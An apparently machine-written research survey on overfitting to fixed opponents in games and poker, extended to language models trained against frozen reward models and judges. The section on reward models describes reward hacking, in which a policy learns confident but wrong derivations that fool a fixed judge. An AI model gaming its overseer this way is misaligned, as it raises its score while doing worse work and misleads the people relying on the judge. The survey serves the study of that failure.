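# Overfitting to a Fixed Opponent and What It Implies for Fixed-Strength Overseers

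## The basic concepts: fixed opponents, exploitability and overseers

In machine learning, overfitting to a fixed opponent means learning to beat one particular adversary by methods that fail against others. A poker program that practises against a single unchanging opponent can learn that opponent's habits and little else about poker. Training language models raises a similar concern, although there is no opponent. Developers train them to earn high marks from a grader, often another neural network, which in many cases stays the same throughout training. Both situations raise the question of what a system learns when its opponent or grader never changes.

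### How a fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) summarizes the standard set-up, in which the learner faces an environment with no other players and tries to maximize the total reward it can expect from then on.

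Now put a second player into the environment and hold its policy still. Its moves reach the learner much as dice rolls would, uncertain one by one but with probabilities that stay the same. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build on this fact: once one player's policy is fixed, a two-player game is a single-agent problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the policy that scores highest in it. Game theorists call that policy the best response. If v(π, σ) stands for the average score of policy π against policy σ, then

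best response to σ = the π that maximizes v(π, σ).

Training against a fixed opponent keeps the environment stationary, which means it responds to the learner by the same rules throughout. This is useful because, as Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues point out in *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, the convergence guarantees of most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a stationary environment, and a learning opponent makes the environment non-stationary. The drawback is that σ is the only opponent in the formula.

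To find out how a policy would fare against somebody else, researchers look at its worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, there is a score that a player can guarantee by good play whatever the other side does. This is the value of the game, v*. The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which its worst case falls short of that value:

exploitability of π = v* − (the minimum of v(π, σ) over all opponents σ).

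A policy π gets its lowest expected payoff when the opponent plays a best response to it. For a pair of policies, one in each seat, Timbers and colleagues average the amounts by which the two policies' lowest payoffs fall short of the value of the game. A policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can push its expected payoff below that value.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible positions. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version (about 10^160) or Go (about 10^170). Timbers and colleagues therefore estimate exploitability by deliberately overfitting a new learner to the frozen policy and recording how much the learner wins.

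Match results are a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In Leduc poker, a six-card toy version, the same researchers trained an agent with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It lost to a near-equilibrium program by a seemingly moderate 0.72 per game, but against best responses its two shortfalls summed to 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that acts at random. Exploitability also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it succeeds.

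### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The value of rock-paper-scissors is then 0, and the only equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the example of an opponent that deviates slightly from this strategy, playing 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Always playing paper against this opponent wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average score of 0.1.

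| Learner's policy | Against 40/30/30 | Against one third each | Against its own best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that trains to perfection against the 40/30/30 player plays paper every time. It loses every game to anyone who plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the largest possible, compared with 0.1 for the opponent it learned to beat. Against a less exploitable mix of 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best response is still paper every time, so the learner's exploitability stays at 1 while its profit falls to 0.01 per game. Schmid notes more generally that, near the uniform mix, small changes in the opponent's frequencies can change the best response while barely changing the value.

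Training against a better fixed opponent does not produce robust play, even if that opponent is perfect. As the third column of the table shows, every policy earns 0 against the equilibrium player, including the most exploitable ones, so the learner has no reason to prefer an even mix to always playing rock. In richer games, an equilibrium opponent does punish some mistakes. An equilibrium poker player, for example, still takes money from someone who folds every good hand. But the actions that an equilibrium strategy mixes all have equal payoffs against an equilibrium opponent, so the learner cannot work out the right proportions from the reward.

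Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) studied less contrived opponents in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. They had 43 programs from old competitions, some of them weak on purpose, play matches of 1,000 throws. When they trained learners against each program separately, the best learner won by a net 420 throws on average, compared with 316 for the best exploiter already in the pool. Most of these hand-written programs therefore had weaknesses that a dedicated learner could find. A player that always threw rock lost by 610 throws on average across the pool and by the full 1,000 against its toughest opponent. Uniform random play averaged 0.

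Uniform random play averages zero against these programs, which is safe but unimpressive. The strongest program, Greenberg, won by 288 throws on average, and no other program beat it by more than about 4. It could win heavily and lose little because it keeps adapting during the match, running several predictors of the opponent's next throw and switching to whichever strategy has been working. A policy that has settled on always playing paper lacks this protection. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average winnings nor exploitability is enough by itself to measure a player, and on exploitability alone, no player could do better than uniform random play.

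### Self-play, cycles and fictitious play

The obvious remedy for overfitting to a fixed opponent is to train against one that improves along with the learner. In self-play, that opponent is the learner itself or one of its earlier versions. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains how the success of self-play depends on the game.

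A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the result of a match between v and w is the difference in their ratings, f(v) − f(w). In such a game, the agent that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so in principle a learner could train against any fixed opponent and reach the same solution. In practice, a fixed opponent may be too weak, because once the learner wins nearly every game, the results carry almost no information about how to improve. Self-play solves this by supplying opponents of matching strength.

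Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings because it is non-transitive. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic when each agent's results average to zero over all opponents, so that losses against some opponents offset any gains against others. They prove that every game in the broad class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A fixed opponent is dangerous because of the cyclic part, where an agent that improves against one opponent can get worse against another.

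Naive self-play, in which the learner always trains against its latest version, carries the same risk. A learner that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents on repeated rock-paper-scissors for 10,000 episodes and plotted how their behaviour changed. Under naive self-play, the plots circled. Drawing opponents from past versions reduced the circling, although the agents still drifted in order from rock-like to paper-like play. The evidence is visual and comes from a single small game, but it agrees with the theory.

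Averaging the policies of a cycling learner happens to work in rock-paper-scissors, because a full cycle contains each throw equally often, but Schmid gives a two-action game where it fails. If both players choose A, the first wins 1 from the second; if both choose B, the first wins 4; if they differ, the second wins 2 from the first. At equilibrium, both play A two thirds of the time. When the players take turns best-responding to each other's last action, each alternates between A and B forever, so each player's average policy plays A half the time. At that mix, a best-responding opponent wins an average of 0.5 per game against the first player and 1 per game against the second, even though the game's value is 0.

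Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, fixes this with a small change. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes the procedure. At each step, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. The new action is added to the player's own record, where after k rounds it has a weight of only 1/(k + 1), so the averages move more and more slowly. Because an overused action stays in the record, the other side keeps punishing it until the balance returns. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game these averages approach the set of equilibrium strategies. Their exploitability therefore approaches zero, even though the individual moves remain as exploitable as before.

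The guarantee has limits. Moon shows that when a game has a range of equilibria, the average may keep moving among them without settling, which is harmless in zero-sum games because exploitability still goes to zero. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to reach equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example of a three-by-three game in which it cycles indefinitely. Convergence can also be slow, and according to Schmid the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Heinrich and Silver nonetheless made a version work with neural networks. One network learns a best response to the other players' past behaviour, and a second learns to imitate the average of the agent's own past responses. In Leduc poker their agents came close to equilibrium, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged.

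### Reward models, judges and the two scores

A language model that writes a summary or gives advice has no opponent and usually no final score, so developers have to supply the reward. They can ask people which output they prefer in each of many pairs, then use those preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. They can also show the output to a judge, which may be a language model or a person, and use the verdict as the reward. A reward model or judge is a fixed-strength overseer if its ability does not grow while the policy trains against it.

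*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), gives a recent example of a fixed overseer. In its simplest setup, a policy writes solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller language model, which is never updated, judges each solution by voting eight times on whether the final answer is right, and the reward is the share of favourable votes. When given the problems to solve, the judge gets about two thirds of them right. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Kenton and colleagues chose this imbalance to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of a stronger successor.

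The proxy score is the score an overseer awards. The true score is the quality that the award should measure, which here is the correctness of the answer. Mathematics is convenient for research because an answer key provides the true score. Kenton and colleagues used that score for measurement and kept it out of the judge-based training. Most of the tasks that developers would like to hand to a judge have no answer key.

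The two scores diverge when a policy can trigger the overseer's errors. For example, a judge might accept every right answer and reject ordinary wrong ones, but accept 80% of wrong answers that come with a long, confident derivation. On problems the policy can solve 60% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average and a confident bluff scores 0.8. Training therefore pushes the policy towards bluffing, which raises the proxy score from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers the true score from 0.6 to 0. Raising the proxy score through the overseer's errors rather than through better work is called reward hacking. It requires only an algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more frequent, not an intention to deceive.

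*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the term "helper" for any model that helps to train or check another. It argues that the risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The main system has little direct incentive to exploit a helper that only inspects it after training, but when the helper supplies the training signal, training partly rewards exploiting it. The essay therefore rates the risk as high for training on a learned reward model and as low to medium for plain imitation of human examples, though these ratings are subjective. To show that skill alone does not protect a helper, it cites programs that were built to beat one superhuman Go AI and succeeded.

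The comparison to test is between a policy trained against a frozen judge and a learner trained against a frozen opponent. In both cases, training searches for whatever scores highest against something that doesn't adapt. The judge's systematic errors correspond to the opponent's extra 10% of rock, and the confident bluff corresponds to paper. Unlike an opposing player, a judge isn't rewarded when the policy fails, and the comparison may break down there or elsewhere. If it holds, long training against a frozen judge should produce outputs that exploit that judge's particular errors. The proxy score should keep rising after the true score has stalled or begun to fall, and the same outputs should be less likely to fool a second judge with different errors.

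## Game players trained against a fixed program

If a learner learns to exploit one opponent's weaknesses and little else, it should beat that opponent by a wide margin but struggle against unfamiliar ones. One way to test this is to train two learners that differ only in their opponents. One trains against a fixed program and the other against itself or its past versions, and each then plays opponents it has never met. Researchers have run versions of this experiment in board games, robot air hockey, a video game, a card game and simple text games for language models.

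### Early work and the choice of learning algorithm

Concern about narrow practice predates deep learning. Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, studied how to prepare a game-playing program for competition and argued for a broad variety of training experience, with play at many levels. Adding variety through random choices was unreliable preparation, and a program that directed its own training could overlook important situations. A blend of expert guidance and self-directed practice worked particularly well. Epstein also noted that some games naturally provide variety, while others require the trainer to add it.

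Nearly two decades later, van der Ree and Wiering (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in the game of Othello*, compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. According to Hernandez and colleagues' summary, the better method depended on the learning algorithm. TD(λ), which learns to estimate how good a position is by comparing successive estimates, learned best from self-play. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available move, did better when trained against a fixed opponent.

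Hernandez and colleagues compare this result with a study of a fast-paced fighting game, in which DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, performed badly when its opponents were learning at the same time and well when they were fixed. This is probably because DQN trains repeatedly on stored experience, some of which comes from earlier versions of an opponent that has since changed. That doesn't explain why TD(λ) didn't have the same trouble in Othello, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that a board game and a fighting game are too different to support a joint conclusion. Still, the Othello result shows that a program doesn't always learn more from self-play than from a fixed opponent.

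The opponents used for testing can also affect which training method looks best. In *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) also used Othello, and scored their players separately against a fixed heuristic program, players produced by other methods, and top-ranked players. Evolutionary methods did best against the fixed program, so a study that used only that test would have ranked them first without measuring how they did against other opponents.

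### Air hockey and Pong

The most lopsided result comes from robot air hockey. Orsula (2024, *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*) built an entry for the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023, in which two robot arms play 15-minute matches. The organizers supplied a simulator and a baseline program that uses only a few of the possible strategies. Orsula trained one agent against a varied pool of opponents and another, with the same configuration, against the baseline alone.

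In each episode, the learner played a frozen agent drawn at random from the pool. Every 1,000 episodes, a frozen copy of the learner joined the pool, up to a limit of 25. In the full version of the recipe, the pool began with the baseline and eight saved versions of each of three earlier agents. Those agents had learned different styles because Orsula rewarded them differently. The aggressive agent's reward for scoring a goal equaled its penalty for conceding one, the defensive agent got no reward for scoring, and the balanced agent's reward for scoring was in between.

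| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-only agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Pool-trained agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-only agent against the pool-trained agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The baseline-only agent beat the program it had trained against by more than twice the pool-trained agent's margin. It then lost to the pool-trained agent by almost as much as it had beaten the program. Neither agent had played the other before.

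These scores also show that margins in air hockey are far from transitive. The baseline-only agent beat the baseline by 14.4 goals and the pool-trained agent beat it by 5.9, so ratings would predict that the baseline-only agent would beat the pool-trained agent by 8.5 goals, but it lost by 13.6. The pool-trained agent beats both of the others and the baseline loses to both, so there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle. But anyone who compared the two agents only by their scores against the baseline would have picked the weaker one.

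The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and practises on sequences generated by that model. Orsula expected the randomness in these sequences to prepare an agent for unfamiliar strategies, but the result refuted this hypothesis. Training also included physical disturbances, noise in the observations and actions, and moments when the agent lost track of the puck. None of this made up for the lack of other opponents, presumably because noise varies the physics and the sensors but not how the opponent plays. Orsula calls the results preliminary, and the comparison involves one agent from each regime, although a swing this large is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

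In Pong, an agent can learn to exploit a weakness of the particular opponent it trains against. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained a standard DQN agent for 45 million steps against the opponent built into the Atari version of the game. After a few million steps, the agent had perfected what they called a "kill shot", always aimed at the upper or lower part of the board, where the built-in opponent could not return it.

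They then trained other agents against past versions of themselves, using two schemes:

- Pool agents played a random choice from the five most recent frozen copies, with a new copy and a new draw every 250,000 steps.
- Chainer agents played only their immediate predecessor. Once the learner averaged more than 15 points over ten matches of a game played to 21, it became the next opponent. The chain started from the kill-shot agent.

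The Chainer agents beat the kill-shot agent with average scores between 16.7 and 20. This is weak evidence of general skill, because the first Chainer agent had trained against that opponent. The Pool agents are a better test because they had trained only against past versions of themselves. A Pool agent averaged 18.2 against the kill-shot agent after 500,000 training steps, about a ninetieth of the kill-shot agent's own training, and 20.4 after 25 million.

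He et al. also trained fresh attackers against each frozen agent, much as Timbers et al. do to estimate exploitability. Against the kill-shot agent, the attackers reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps. The Pool and Chainer agents were harder to beat, and later versions were harder than earlier ones.

In a third test, He and colleagues used a linear formula to predict where the ball would land on the agent's side from the activity of the network's last layer. The formula explained 41% of the variation for the kill-shot agent, against 55% for a Pool agent and 57% for a Chainer agent. An agent whose shots seldom come back has less need to predict the ball's flight. The differences are moderate, though, and a linear formula can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

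DQN was also the algorithm that struggled against learning opponents in the fighting game. It may have coped in Pong because the opponents were frozen copies that changed only at intervals, so the environment stayed the same between changes.

### A case where self-play won on the fixed opponent's own ground

In air hockey, specializing against a program at least helped against that program. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) found a case where it did not. Big 2 is a card game for four players. Each starts with 13 cards hidden from the others, players take turns to beat the current combination or pass, and the first to get rid of every card wins. Patwa wrote a rule-based player called Smart, whose rules take into account, for example, how many cards a move sheds and whether it leaves weak single cards behind.

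Patwa compared three kinds of training opponent: the learner's current policy, saved earlier versions of it, and Smart alone. Patwa trained agents against each using PPO, which adjusts move probabilities directly in small steps, and Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the final score each move leads to and chooses the move with the highest estimate. In the evaluation, the trained agent played 1,000 games against three copies of the same test opponent, so a player no better than the others would win 25%. The test opponents were Smart, Random, and Greedy, which plays its weakest legal combination.

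| Algorithm and training opposition | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, earlier selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

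With either algorithm, the agent trained against itself beat Smart more often than the agent trained only against Smart. This cannot hold in the limit, because with enough training and exploration, an agent that faces only Smart should approach the best response to Smart. The Smart-trained agent's lower win rate therefore reflects limited training, which was 320,000 games per agent on a laptop.

Patwa's explanation is that a deterministic opponent keeps leading games into the same few kinds of position, while a learner facing itself always has an opponent of its own level. Some of the advantage may also be due to self-play producing more data. In current self-play, the policy plays all four seats and learns from the decisions made in each, whereas against Smart it plays only one. The same number of games therefore yields about four times as many decisions to learn from under self-play.

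The gaps are also modest. With 1,000 games per entry, the difference between two win rates near 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from the luck of the deal. PPO's gap of 5.7 points against Smart is larger than luck would usually produce, but Monte Carlo Q's gap of 2.6 points is not. Each entry comes from a single training run, and Patwa advises caution about small differences. Changing only PPO's bonus for varied play moved its win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, which is as much as changing the opposition did.

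The Big 2 results show no collapse like the one in air hockey. The PPO agent trained only against Smart still won more than half its games against Greedy, twice what an average player would win. Epstein's remark about games that supply their own variety may apply here, since each shuffle deals new hands even when the other players never change. Monte Carlo Q also did slightly better against all three test opponents when it trained against Smart alone than when it trained against its own earlier versions. Patwa suggests that training against old versions wastes time on mistakes the learner has already learned to punish.

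### Language models against a fixed Gemini opponent

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a simple negotiation game by writing out their reasoning and then a move. They mainly wanted to know whether the practice would carry over to mathematics and general reasoning. With self-play on all three games, a small Qwen3 model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no benchmark problems.

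For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, the language model Mistral-Small-3, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Against the two language models, the learner made some early progress and then levelled off, with smaller reasoning gains than under self-play. They conclude that the learner had found exploitable strategies and stopped developing, and cite these win rates as confirmation.

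| Training step | Learner trained on Gemini, against Gemini | Self-play learner, against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The win rates alone cannot support that reading, because a learner that was getting better at the games in general would also win more often against Gemini. The steady 50% in the other column doesn't show continued learning either. A self-play learner faces a nearly identical player, so it would score 50% even if it had stopped improving.

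In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested their self-play model against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which is from the same model family as the fixed training opponent. Over the three training games, the self-play model won about 47% of the time on average, compared with about 18% for the model before training. This is also a large rise against a fixed opponent, but it cannot come from practising on that opponent's weaknesses, because the self-play model had not trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

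The smaller gains on the reasoning benchmarks are better evidence, because the benchmarks measure something other than beating Gemini. These gains show that practice against Gemini transferred less, but not why. The learner may have learned to exploit Gemini, or the two may have been so badly matched at the start that one-sided results taught it little. Playing the Gemini-trained learner against other models of similar strength, as Orsula did with the air hockey agents, could help separate these explanations. If it had learned mainly to exploit Gemini, its win rate should drop sharply against them. Training an attacker against the frozen learner, as in Pong, would give a second check.

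Testing against a fixed opponent can also hide large differences in skill. Liu and colleagues trained three specialists by self-play, each on a single game, and tested them on Pig Dice, which none of them had practised. All three won between 97% and 99% of their games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. When they played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 56.7% and the negotiation specialist 1.1%.

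Self-play could also fail in this study. Because one network plays both sides, every game rewards it in one role and penalizes it in the other. Liu and colleagues stabilized training by keeping a separate running average of results for each role and rewarding the model only for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. As in Othello, the benefit of self-play depended on the algorithm used with it.

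### Narrow opposition and fixed opposition

Training against an opponent that changes can be as narrow as training against a fixed one. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play in a competitive game overfitted to each other. Their win rate against one another stayed near 50%, so the usual training statistic did not reveal the problem, just as the 50% in SPIRAL could not have revealed a stalled learner. Replacing the co-adapting opponent in 20% of episodes with a fixed one that moved at random restored the win rate on the study's generalization test to 77.1%.

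That result is easier to explain if the danger comes from meeting only one way of playing than if it comes from the opponent being fixed. Two agents that adapt to each other can settle into a style of their own and stop reaching the situations that other players would create. An agent learns little strategy from a random player, but random moves do lead to those situations. Using a random player as the only opponent ruined training in SPIRAL, whereas using one for a fifth of the training added variety that the main opponent lacked.

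The air hockey experiment supports the same conclusion, even though Orsula presents it as a comparison of training with and without self-play. Every opponent in the successful agent's pool was frozen. The pool differed from the baseline in two ways: it held up to 25 opponents with different styles, and its membership changed as the learner improved. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Training a third agent against a large, varied pool that never changed would help separate them. If variety matters most, that agent should perform nearly as well as the one trained on the growing pool.

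Opponents have to differ in ways that expose the learner's mistakes, which is why league training adds agents whose purpose is to find those mistakes. Adding more opponents is not enough. Earlier versions of one learner tend to resemble each other, and in Big 2 a learner trained against a collection of them learned less than one trained against the current version alone. Epstein had already found randomly chosen variety unreliable. Changing the opponents during training helps for a separate reason, because it keeps them at the learner's level.

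For overseers, this distinction suggests two separate changes to a frozen judge. Developers can update it as the policy improves, as they do with co-trained critics, or add other judges with different blind spots. If a single judge adapts to a single policy, the two could still repeat the failure in *Territory Paint Wars* and settle into habits that no outside reader would accept.

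## Poker: the measured cost of exploiting a known opponent

The air hockey and Pong experiments could only test a sample of opponents to estimate how badly a specialized agent might lose to an unfamiliar one. In small poker variants such as Kuhn and Leduc, a computer can calculate exactly the exploitability of any fixed policy, which is how much it could lose to a worst-case opponent. Poker is also scored by the amount won or lost, so the gain from exploiting one opponent and the possible loss to another are measured in the same unit.

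Much of the research uses two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. Researchers measure winnings in millibets per hand (mb), where a millibet is a thousandth of the fixed bet used in the first two rounds. Folding every hand loses 750 mb, and a strong player hopes to win about 50. Luck matters so much that confirming an edge of 10 mb takes more than a million hands.

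The game has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, too many for the computers of 2007 to search, so researchers worked with a simplified game, called an abstraction, that groups hands of similar strength and treats each group as a single hand. One abstraction had 6.45 × 10^9 states, few enough to compute best responses.

### Best responses to seven programs

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built a counter-strategy to each of seven poker programs. They watched each program play, typically for five million hands, against a player that called or raised at random and never folded. This player drew the program into as many situations as possible. They then counted how often the program folded, called and raised in each situation of a simplified version of the game, and used those frequencies as a model of the program. The model always called in situations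 they had never observed. Finally, they computed a best response to the model.

All seven counter-strategies beat their targets, by between 33 and 2,170 mb. Each also played the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5, and the counter-strategies lost 42 of these 49 pairings. Even A60, a failed early attempt at an exploitive player, beat the six counter-strategies built for other programs, though it lost to CFR5 by 93 mb and to the counter-strategy built to beat it by 2,170 mb. That counter-strategy lost to CFR5 by 620 mb, which is not much better than folding every hand.

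Even a small change in the opponent made a counter-strategy less effective. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same solver and the same simplified game and differed only in how long the solver had run. The counter-strategy to S1399 won 75 mb against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 mb won by the counter-strategy to S1239.

### Restricted Nash response

The same paper proposes a compromise for a player who has a model of the opponent but doesn't fully trust it. Suppose the opponent is a new version of a familiar program and will probably play 75% of hands as before. It could play the other 25% in any way, including one designed to punish someone who exploits the old version.

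To prepare for this, Johanson and colleagues change the rules of the game. Before each hand, a biased coin that the learner cannot see decides how the opponent will play. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it may play however it likes. They then solve the changed game for an equilibrium, and the learner's side of that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. Since the free part of the opponent does whatever hurts the learner most, the learner ends up maximizing

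p × (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (winnings against the worst opponent).

Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response. For values in between, an extra unit of exploitability is worth accepting only if it adds at least (1 − p)/p units of winnings against the model. This threshold is a third of a unit at p = 0.75 and about a hundredth at p = 0.99.

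Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with equal or lower exploitability can win more against the model. A policy that did so would have a higher first term in the formula and a second term at least as high, so the learner would have produced it instead.

A little caution can make a strategy much less exploitable while keeping most of its winnings. Against the rock-paper-scissors player who throws 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, always playing paper wins 0.1 per game but has an exploitability of 1. Replacing a third of the paper with rock lowers the winnings to 0.067 and the exploitability to 0.33. Rock only breaks even against this player, but it beats the scissors that would punish paper. Mixing the best response with the equilibrium strategy, by playing paper a third of the time and at random otherwise, gives the same exploitability but wins only 0.033.

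The restricted Nash response moves between these policies as p changes. It is the even mix when p is below about 0.83, two thirds paper and one third rock when p is between about 0.83 and 0.95, and always paper above that. The first change in policy therefore gains two thirds of the available profit and adds one third of the exploitability, while the second gains the remaining third of the profit and adds the other two thirds of the exploitability.

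Poker has the same kind of curve, with many more steps. A best response takes the most profitable action in every situation, even where it barely beats a much safer one. As p falls from 1, the learner first gives up these small advantages, which reduces its winnings only slightly but removes a lot of risk. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson's (2007) master's thesis, reports that lowering p from 1 to 0.99 against PsOpti4, or to 0.95 against A80, drastically cut exploitability for a small loss of winnings. At p = 1, the best responses to both programs had exploitabilities of several thousand millibets in the simplified game.

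For the main test, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each opponent so that exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 mb. The table compares the resulting players with the plain best responses, in millibets per hand. "Worst other result" is the lowest score against the seven programs other than the target.

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, worst other result | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, worst other result |
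|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 |

Playing safely reduced winnings by almost nothing against the three S programs, but cut them by nearly three quarters against A60 and A80, because a limit of 100 mb rules out most ways to exploit a very weak opponent. Someone confident of facing A60 could accept a looser limit and win more. The tradeoff between exploitation and robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and the person who sets p chooses the balance. Developers of language models make a comparable choice when they limit how far training may move a policy from its starting point.

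The researchers also tested whether the counter-strategies worked against unfamiliar opponents. They gave an algorithm a team of four counter-strategies and let it learn which one to use during a 1,000-hand match. Against two independently developed programs from a 2006 competition, the team of restricted responses won more than CFR5 did, and the team of best responses did worse than both. The two programs apparently shared weaknesses with the programs used to build the team, and the restricted responses had learned to exploit those weaknesses rather than one program's quirks.

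### Models built from limited observations

In S1239's row of the table, the cautious player won slightly more from its target than the best response did. This is possible because the best response was to a model of S1239, which differs from the program itself. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built a model of an overly aggressive program from a million observed hands and computed restricted Nash responses to it. As p rose, the responses won more from the model but eventually did markedly worse against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the learner easier to exploit and also worse at exploiting its opponent.

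The source of the hands also mattered. A million hands of the program playing itself were useless for this purpose because they left out situations that the program avoids in self-play. The model called in those situations, so the learner trained to exploit calls that the real program might never make.

Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data-biased response, replaces the single p with a separate probability for each situation. If the researchers have observed the opponent n times in a situation, one version of the method forces it to follow the model there with probability

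P_max × n / (n + 1),

where P_max is a ceiling that plays the role of the old p. With a ceiling of 1, the probability is 0 for a situation never observed, 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. The learner thus exploits habits it has good evidence for and prepares for the worst elsewhere.

This version did not overfit even with the ceiling at 1, and neither did two others that reached full confidence only after about ten observations. A version that reached full confidence after a single observation still overfitted, so the arbitrary guesses about unseen situations were only part of the problem. With a rule that raised confidence in equal steps over ten observations, a model built from 100 hands brought little profit, but it added only slightly to the risk when the ceiling was below 1. Hands from self-play also became useful.

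The problem also occurs outside poker. In *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, Wu, Tang and colleagues trained an attacker in a football simulation against a model that imitated recorded play. The attacker quickly overfitted to the model, which hurt its win rate against the real opponent. They instead propose training the model alongside the attacker, rewarding the model for beating the attacker and penalizing it for departing from the recorded play. The attacker then has to prepare for the toughest opponent consistent with that play, much as in a data-biased response.

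### Overfitting to a simplified game

A player that ignores its opponents and aims only for equilibrium can overfit as well. Programmers computed equilibria of simplified games and hoped the resulting strategies would be hard to exploit in real hold'em. For years nobody could check, because a conventional best-response calculation would have taken ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to 76 processor-days, mainly by handling together all the private hands that fit the same public cards and bets.

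Seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition had measured exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mb. Match results had given little sign of this range. For example, the least exploitable program lost by 3 mb to one with an exploitability of 300. PULPO, which won the event for highest total winnings, had an exploitability of 399. It had given up safety for better results against weak opponents.

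Johanson and colleagues then followed a solver as it adjusted its strategy for a simplified game over billions of rounds. The strategy's exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly for the rest of the run.

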